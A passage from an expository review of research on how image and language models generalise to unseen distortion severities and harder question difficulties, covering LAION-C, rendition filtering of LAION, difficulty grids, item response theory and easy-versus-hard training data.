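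Researchers still use the older tests on such models. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses ImageNet-C and its small-photo counterpart, CIFAR-10-C, but runs CIFAR-10-C only at severity 5 to save computing time. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares people with 31 models, including several versions of CLIP, on distortions such as uniform noise and low contrast. If the models' training data included these distortions, the comparison is still informative, but it no longer measures how both people and models handle something new.

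### Distortions designed to be new

Li and colleagues tried to restore the original test with distortions too strange to be common on the web. LAION-C has six of them, each at five levels:

- **Mosaic** replaces square tiles of the photo with other photos of similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the photo as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the photo sideways and separates its colours.
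- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the photo with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photos.

The test has 131,040 distorted pictures, made from 273 photos in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues set the distortion levels so that accuracy would fall gradually from almost perfect to chance for either people or a mid-sized network. A score of 60% therefore depends partly on how hard they made the test.

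They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, collecting 11,400 answers. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. Guessing would score 6.25%.

| Model or person | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Stickers | Luminance | Shapes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 53.4% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 67.5% |
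| EVA02-L | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 40.6% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 66.8% |
| ViT-H (CLIP, trained on LAION) | 45.2% | 69.8% | 51.2% | 24.6% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 36.5% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 38.1% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 55.2% |
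| Average person | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 29.1% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 47.0% |

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did far worse than people on most distortions the networks had not trained on. On LAION-C, however, the best models scored higher on average than the best people. The models, including the two chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date as a measure of what AI systems can do.

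The models' lead comes from the luminance checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions, where they were far ahead of people. On mosaic, vertical lines and glitched pictures, the best people and the best models were within 5 points of each other. At the highest level, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise some of those pictures from the background that remains visible. The background could identify a boat on water but not a road sign, since the same street can have any sign.

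The 55.2% for the "best person" also combines the best results of different people, because each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions.

### How much of LAION-C's difficulty is novelty

A low score on a strange distortion could mean that the picture contains nothing left to recognise. Li and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the ViT-H network on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photos with the LAION-C distortions, which gives a matched accuracy for each distortion and level. The network classified 99.8% of clean photos correctly before fine-tuning. At level 5, two of the distortions looked about equally hard before fine-tuning and very different afterwards:

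| Level 5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Difficulty | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | 19.4% | 90.0% | 9.8 points | 70.6 points |
| Mosaic | 14.7% | 47.7% | 52.1 points | 33.0 points |

Missing training data explains 88% of the drop on vertical lines, about the same share as for severe blur in Vasiljevic and colleagues' experiment. It explains only 39% of the drop on mosaics, where the tiles seem to have destroyed much of the information. The shortfall for vertical lines started at 16 points at level 1 and grew at every level after that. For mosaics it peaked at 55 points at level 4 and then fell, because even the fine-tuned network could not classify many of the level 5 pictures correctly.

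Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned accuracies as an upper bound that no ordinary model should reach, but a CLIP network from OpenAI scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard without this fine-tuning, above the fine-tuned ViT-H's 97.8%. The paper's scores for geometric shapes and stickers are also inconsistent, so the shortfalls for these two distortions are unreliable. For example, the ViT-H score for geometric shapes before fine-tuning is 64.4% in one table, but the level-by-level figures in another average about 12%.

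### Whether the new distortions are really new

LAION-C has to contain distortions that are absent from web data, or at least very rare in it. Li and colleagues give two measurements as evidence that it does. Models do worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two collections of pictures differ, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but only about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

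Neither finding shows that these distortions are absent from LAION. The fine-tuning results show that a distortion can be hard because it destroys information, rather than because it is new to the model. FID compares the average and spread of two collections' features, so a small number of matching pictures would hardly change it. Yet in Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise, a small number of matching pictures was enough to keep the error low. Photo mosaics and glitch art are also established styles, so LAION presumably contains some examples.

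The difference between the two tests may matter less than expected for ranking models. Across 40 models, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that about 83% of all pairs of models were in the same order on both tests. Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreements, but someone choosing between two models would usually make the same choice with either test.

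A distortion can also stop being new if it enters the training data. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but its pictures are publicly available, and a future collection of web pictures could include them. Research on language models has the same problem when the training text is secret. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses newly written test items that no existing model can have seen, which works until those items become training data too.

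*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) treats novelty as a matter of degree instead. It assumes that CLIP was probably trained on most existing kinds of picture, and tests it on 33 datasets that differ in how unfamiliar they are. This avoids having to prove that any kind was absent from the training data, but the results depend on how unfamiliarity is measured.

### Filtering a kind out of the training data

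The other approach is to keep the test set unchanged and remove the kind of variation it tests from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this for "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. CLIP had done well on test sets of renditions, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalise from photos to drawings.

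The team started with a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, about 200 million pictures. One member labelled 19,000 of them as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept the fine texture of real objects. The team then trained classifiers to apply these labels to the rest. They accepted a picture as natural or as a rendition only if the classifier's confidence was above a threshold, set so that 98% of the accepted labels were correct on a validation set. This gave them 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, and left out nearly two thirds of the collection.

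They trained CLIP from scratch on the natural pictures and compared it with versions trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives the average accuracy on these cleaned test sets.

| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
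| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. It was 23 points lower than with the third training set. This comparison is more informative than the one with the random selection, which also contains many ambiguous pictures that may have helped with renditions. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so collecting more natural pictures would probably not have removed it.

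With hundreds of possible classes, 17.8% is far above chance, so the network did transfer something from photos to drawings. The more natural pictures it had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that training on web data creates an illusion of generalisation.

If 2% of the 57 million pictures that passed this strict filter should have been rejected, more than a million are not clearly natural, and some of those will be renditions. The 17.8% would then be slightly too high as an estimate for a network that had never seen a drawing. The effect may be small. At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures are renditions, and accuracy hardly changed when the team trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without them. The team also did not control which objects appeared in each set. If some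 objects are common in drawings but rare in photos, part of the shortfall comes from missing objects rather than missing styles.

Removing copies of the test pictures from training is not enough to hold back a whole kind of variation. In earlier work, Mayilvahanan and other colleagues deleted LAION pictures that closely resembled those in several test sets, and CLIP still did well. The new filter showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions. For a blizzard test, the equivalent mistake would be to remove the test photos from training but leave in all other blizzard photos.

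### Severity tests on models with unknown training data

A team could use the same kind of filter to restore a severity cut-off. It would label several thousand web pictures by how heavy the snow is, train a program to remove everything above level 2, and train a network from scratch on the rest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their procedure to work for other conditions if a small labelled set is enough to tell them apart. Levels of snow would be harder to tell apart than photos and sketches, because there is no clear boundary between light and heavy snow. A filter strict enough to keep out blizzards would also discard many pictures of light snow. Training would also take a lot of computing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 28 CLIP networks took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, or nearly 300 hours each, even with one of the smaller designs.

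Most teams would instead take a pretrained model and apply the cut-off only to fine-tuning. They would then know which levels they had added but not the true value of k. Suppose a model fine-tuned on snow levels 0 and 1 correctly classifies 85% of signs at level 5, and the same model fine-tuned on all levels classifies 88%. The gap could be only 3 points because the model extrapolates well from light snow, or because it was already trained on thousands of web images of blizzards.

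A carmaker may not care which explanation is right. If it plans to start from this model, its own blizzard pictures would add only the 3 points, which may not be worth the cost of filming them. The test still works for this purpose, but it no longer measures extrapolation, so a small shortfall would be a poor reason to expect the model to cope with a condition that is rare on the web.

An invented distortion with several levels would approximate the original test more closely. For vertical lines at level 5, Li and colleagues already report two of the necessary figures, 19.4% without any training on the distortion and 90.0% after training on it. Fine-tuning the same network on level 1 alone would show how much of the 70.6-point gap can be closed by training on a mild version. The result would apply to bent lines, and weather may behave differently.

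Any such test also needs severity levels that match difficulty for the model being tested. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested four families of models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, most of them at low, middle and high severity. Visual severity only weakly predicted difficulty. Low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on one set of questions, often more than severe changes to colour or brightness did. For these models, training only on low-severity alterations of every kind would include some of the harder pictures and hold back easier ones.

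## Training on every difficulty level in turn

A full grid extends the held-back test to every pairing of training and test levels. A team trains one model on each level, then tests each model on all the levels. Six levels of snow would give six models and 36 scores. If the rows are training levels and the columns are test levels, both running from mild to severe, the held-back test is the top right corner.

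The diagonal of the grid, where the training and test levels match, gives M(s). In each column, the diagonal score minus the score at the top is therefore the shortfall from training only on the mildest level. The bottom left corner shows how well a classifier trained only on severe pictures classifies mild ones, which a held-back test never measures. Rows can also be cumulative. Robey's classifiers were trained on levels 0 and 1 together, so they belong in a row for "up to level 1". The two training severities that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared on CURE-TSR would fill two rows.

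The best score in a column is sometimes off the diagonal, where the training and test levels differ. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) trained and tested image classifiers at different strengths of random noise. The highest accuracy in the grid came from training at strength 0.02 and testing at 0.01. Even on clean pictures, training with a little noise (0.01) worked best. At high noise, training at or below the test strength seemed to work better. The best score in the column is therefore a better estimate of what a classifier could achieve at level s, and Kang and colleagues used it for their reference accuracies. Using only the diagonal score can understate the shortfall.

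### Questions in place of weather

The largest recent grids use language models, and their levels are the difficulty of questions rather than the severity of weather. Snow doesn't change a sign's correct label, and each CURE-TSR sign exists at every level, so the columns of a snow grid would show the same signs. A harder question is a different question with a different answer, and it may require other knowledge. A hard algebra problem, for example, has no easy version with the same answer. These grids are therefore good evidence about how to read such a table, but weak evidence about how classifiers perform in severe snow.

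In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published complete grids of results for competition mathematics. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had sorted the problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule (level 1) to reasoning from axioms (level 5). The table gives accuracy on new questions for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters.

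| Trained on | Test level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 32.5% |
| Level 2 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Level 3 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Level 4 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 5 | 95.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 47.5% |
| No extra training | 92.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 65.0% | 22.5% |

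The held-back accuracy in the top right corner is 32.5% and the matched accuracy below it is 47.5%, a shortfall of 15 points. This accounts for 15 of the 65 points that the model trained on level 1 lost between levels 1 and 5. The other 50 points were lost because the level 5 questions are harder, and training on level 5 did not recover them.

These scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions per level, so the shortfall is six questions. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the shortfall was 2.5 points, or one question. Chen and colleagues also used accuracy on these test questions to choose which version of each model to keep. The level 1 model was therefore chosen partly for its answers at level 5, which is the kind of leak a held-back test is supposed to prevent.

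The team published another pair of grids that tested the models on the training questions, apparently 200 per level. In these grids, the shortfall at level 5 was 5.5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger, reversing the order of the two models. Scores on the diagonal also reflect whatever the models memorised. Neither pair is precise enough to support conclusions from single cells.

A grid of results also needs a row for the model without extra training. Chen and colleagues argue that training on hard questions transfers to easy ones but not the reverse, because the larger model scored 94.5% on level 1 after training on level 5, but only 52.0% on level 5 after training on level 1. However, the same model scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5 before any of this training. Neither kind of training improved its score on the other level, so the difference between the two scores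 shows only that level 5 is harder. Their averages over new questions support the claim somewhat better. The smaller model averaged 72.0% after training on level 1 and 78.5% after training on level 5.

### Ten levels and seven models

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built much larger grids from six sets of questions in science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured difficulty by how well existing language models had answered the questions, using public leaderboard data from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each set.

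To turn those answers into difficulties, they used item response theory, which examiners developed to compare the questions in school and university tests. Its simplest version gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty βᵢ:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 units lower, 12%. An algorithm estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers. When every model has answered every question, this version ranks the questions in the same order as a count of how many models got each one wrong. The formula is more useful when models have answered different questions, because it accounts for some models having answered harder ones.

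Kordi and colleagues also tried versions with more parameters, but in one of these, questions that no model could answer landed near the middle of the scale. The simple ranking barely changed when it was computed from only a quarter of the models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the full ranking.

They divided each set into ten equal bins, from the easiest (0) to the hardest (9), fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, and measured how much each model's accuracy changed. The gains were largest when the training and test bins were close in difficulty and shrank as the bins moved apart. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest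 bins made models worse at easy questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any bin changed accuracy by almost nothing.

The grid has no diagonal because the team used each bin as both the training set and the test set for its level. Without matched accuracy, the shortfall cannot be calculated. Splitting each bin in two would have solved this but made the training sets even smaller. The bins ranged from 76 to about 1,200 questions, and the team used a single random seed.

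The style of the training answers, as well as the difficulty gap, may also have contributed to the falls below the starting accuracy. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, every model got much worse, so they replaced these solutions with correct ones written by language models. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88.4% to 19.7% after fine-tuning on plain questions and answers from the standard training set, even though the training and test problems did not differ in difficulty. Imitating short answers can evidently stop a model from reasoning as it usually does. In the grids of Kordi and colleagues, the pattern around the diagonal is better evidence about difficulty than the negative scores are, because all the bins of a set share the same style of answer.

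### When easy training data was nearly enough

An earlier and more optimistic result came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They wanted to know whether people could train a model for questions too hard for people to label reliably. Their measure compares three accuracies, all on hard test questions:

Supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

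"Easy" is the accuracy after training on easy questions, "Hard" is the accuracy after training on hard questions, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy without any examples. Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap between "Unsupervised" and "Hard". In the main experiments, the team put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model, Llama-2-70b, unchanged, a procedure called in-context learning. In the experiments that did train something, it used 160 questions because it needed the remaining hard questions for the test. It repeated each experiment with five random selections of training data.

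The recovery rate is not very informative when training on hard data barely improves accuracy. On Chen and colleagues' smaller model, training on level 1 recovered 40% of the gap at level 5 (10 points out of 25). On their larger model it recovered 0%, but the whole gap was one question. Similarly, if hard data improved accuracy by 5 points and easy data by 3.5, the recovery rate would be 70%, but the shortfall would be only 1.5 points.

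Kordi and colleagues present their grids as a challenge to this result and suggest that human ideas of difficulty misled earlier researchers. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues found similar recovery with a difficulty measure based on models' errors. The experiments also differ in how much they altered the model. Ten examples in a prompt can draw on a model's existing knowledge but cannot overwrite it, whereas five passes of full fine-tuning can. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out skills the model acquired in its original training. If so, the model had already learned from hard material, and the team withheld hard questions only from the last stage.

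In both papers, results get worse as the gap in difficulty between training and test grows. In the widest test by Hase and colleagues, on university science questions, recovery fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples (ages 13 to 14) to 57% with third-grade examples (ages 8 to 9).

Hase and colleagues add a practical argument for easy data. If hard questions cost twice as much to label, a fixed budget buys twice as many easy ones, and training on the easy ones more often gave the better result on hard tests. Easy data also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Blizzard pictures may also cost more to label and be mislabeled more often.

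### The case for hard data

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for reinforcement learning. They had a model answer each GSM8K training question five times, then trained separate copies on the 10% it failed most often, the 10% it failed least often, or a random 10%. They tested every copy on the ordinary GSM8K test. The table gives the improvement in points and the share of training steps from which the model could learn anything.

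| Model | Gain, easiest | Gain, random | Gain, hardest | Useful steps, easiest | Useful steps, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 8% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 21% | 55% |

The training method explains why easy questions did so badly. It is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and here it samples eight answers to each question and rewards those that beat the group's average. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

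1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that eight sampled answers include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.95 and 8% when p is 0.99. The chance is the same for p and 1 − p, so a question with p = 0.01 is as little use as one with p = 0.99. Hard data therefore helps GRPO only if the model sometimes succeeds.

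Training on hard data beat training on easy data by 22 to 31 points for three of the models, but it beat a random selection by only 1 to 5 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using only easy questions than for using only hard ones. The gains are also suspiciously large. To improve by 39.4 points, Qwen3-14B must have started at 60.6% or lower, yet Chen and colleagues measured 88.4% for an older model half its size. Part of the gain probably came from recovering an ability that the test conditions had suppressed, for instance by rejecting answers in the wrong format.

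Pikus and colleagues also tested the versions of Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder questions from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Within eight attempts, the version trained on hard questions solved six of them (40.0%) and the untrained model solved five (33.3%). The paper reports no average over repeated runs, so its claim of better generalisation to harder problems depends on a difference of one question.

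### Hard pictures

Of these experiments, the closest to traffic signs used vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) took photos from 100 ImageNet categories and had a model name the object in each photo eight times. They called a photo easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on each group separately, using the correct labels and the same number of photos each time. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ImageNet-R consists of renditions such as paintings and cartoons.

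| Fine-tuned on | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy photos | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium photos | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard photos | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Training on hard photos raised accuracy on ordinary photos by 7 points but lowered accuracy on renditions by 14 and on ImageNet-A by 6. Training on medium photos raised accuracy on ordinary photos by the same amount without lowering it on the other two. On the task of finding the object that a phrase describes, training on hard examples changed the same model's accuracy on unfamiliar data by less than a point in either direction.

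Lu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning often generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning because examples that the model always gets wrong have no effect on training. Their argument fits the formula for mixed groups and may partly reconcile their result with that of Pikus and colleagues. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the given label of every hard photo, even when that label is wrong. Guo found that wrong labels are common among the ImageNet pictures that classifiers misclassify, so many of the hard photos here may be mislabelled too. Training on a snowy photo in which nobody could read the sign may do similar damage.

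### Order and mixture

A team that has every difficulty level available for training must still decide how to combine them. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) compared training in order of difficulty with training in random order. They used artificial problems whose difficulty is the number of reasoning steps or a similar count, and their tests included levels above the cut-off.

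On arithmetic problems with a cut-off of five steps, Llama-3.2-1B solved 5% of ten-step problems before training, 60% after reinforcement learning in random order and 63% after reinforcement learning from easy to hard. Neither order was consistently better across models, kinds of problem and training methods. The large gain at ten steps shows that a model can extrapolate well beyond the cut-off when harder problems repeat the same operation more often. Accuracy still fell to an average of 27% on problems with eleven or more steps. Fine-tuning on written solutions did worse than reinforcement learning, and on two of the three kinds of problem it sometimes left models less accurate on the withheld levels than before training.

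Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, likewise found no best order. Easy-to-hard training won on Sudoku (20.5% against 16.4% for random order), random order won on programming (60.7% against 58.0%), and a mixture of the two won on word problems. To explain this, they measured how much a training step at one level helps another. If gᵢ is the gradient of the error at level i, the relative transfer from level j to level i is

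Re(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

A value of 1 means that a small step on level j reduces the error at level i as much as a step on level i would, and a negative value means that the step on level j increases that error. Transfer from the hardest level to the easier ones was strong for Sudoku and weak for the other two tasks, which is why finishing with only hard examples worked only for Sudoku.

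This ratio could be used to preview a grid with little compute, because it requires gradients from one model instead of a trained model for every row. But it describes a single small training step, and transfer can change as training goes on.

Training on a mix of difficulty levels is often a safe choice. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a model trains on questions while a stronger model corrects it. Training on school word problems and training on very advanced mathematics gave average scores within two points of each other, and both generally did worse than training on a set of mixed difficulty.

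### Whose difficulty

These papers define "hard" by school grade, by the number of reasoning steps, by a language model's rating, by one model's failures and by the failures of thousands of models. These definitions often don't match. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with human measures such as grade level, expert ratings and length. Most rank correlations were below 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08.

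One example is a third-grade question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest bin, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river is in the easiest bin.

Human measures of difficulty are still informative. Hase and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as questions became harder by every measure they tried, though the measures correlated only weakly with one another. Measures can correlate weakly across single questions and still show a clear trend in averages over hundreds. But because the correlation is weak, a "hard" group chosen by people contains many questions that are easy for models, so training on the "easy" group withholds fewer hard questions than it appears to.

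Measuring difficulty by how models perform is also flawed, because the result depends on what the models trained on. Li and colleagues' severe vertical lines, for example, would be very hard for a network that had not trained on them but fairly easy for one that had. A difficulty score taken from existing models therefore mixes the difficulty of the condition with the shortfall from not training on it. A grid is meant to separate the two.

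### What this means for severity levels in pictures

CURE-TSR's severity levels are human ratings too, so they may not match how hard the images are for a classifier. Other scales have the same problem. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that one kind of noise in ImageNet-C visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and another only from severity 4. The paper leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

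A team could check its scale with item response theory by running many classifiers on every version of every sign and estimating each picture's difficulty. A level 5 picture whose lens dirt misses the sign would then count as easy. If the classifiers had all trained only on clean signs, the hardest group would mix unreadable pictures with readable but unfamiliar ones. Classifiers trained on all levels would give a better measure of how much information the snow has destroyed.

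Another disadvantage of withholding pictures because classifiers fail on them is that any similar classifier is then guaranteed a low score on those pictures. Difficulty levels set by eye avoid this circularity. A reasonable compromise is to use the visual levels to decide which pictures to withhold, and to report the measured difficulty next to them.

### The cost of a grid

Training on every level in turn requires a separate model for each combination of level, method and repeated run. For snow on CURE-TSR, six levels, Robey's six methods and five runs would require 180 classifiers. Robey's held-back test needed 30, and adding reference classifiers trained on all levels would bring that to 60. The sign network is small, so 180 runs are practical, but the methods that use a generator would also need new generators for the different levels.

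With language models, the compute required grows quickly. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned 420 models for their main grids (ten difficulty bins, six sets of questions and seven language models), each on eight graphics processors. Repeating each run five times would have meant 2,100 runs, which is probably why they used a single seed.

A grid also requires enough labelled data at every level to train a classifier. A carmaker with 200 blizzard pictures can test classifiers on them but has too few to train one, so the blizzard row of the table stays empty.
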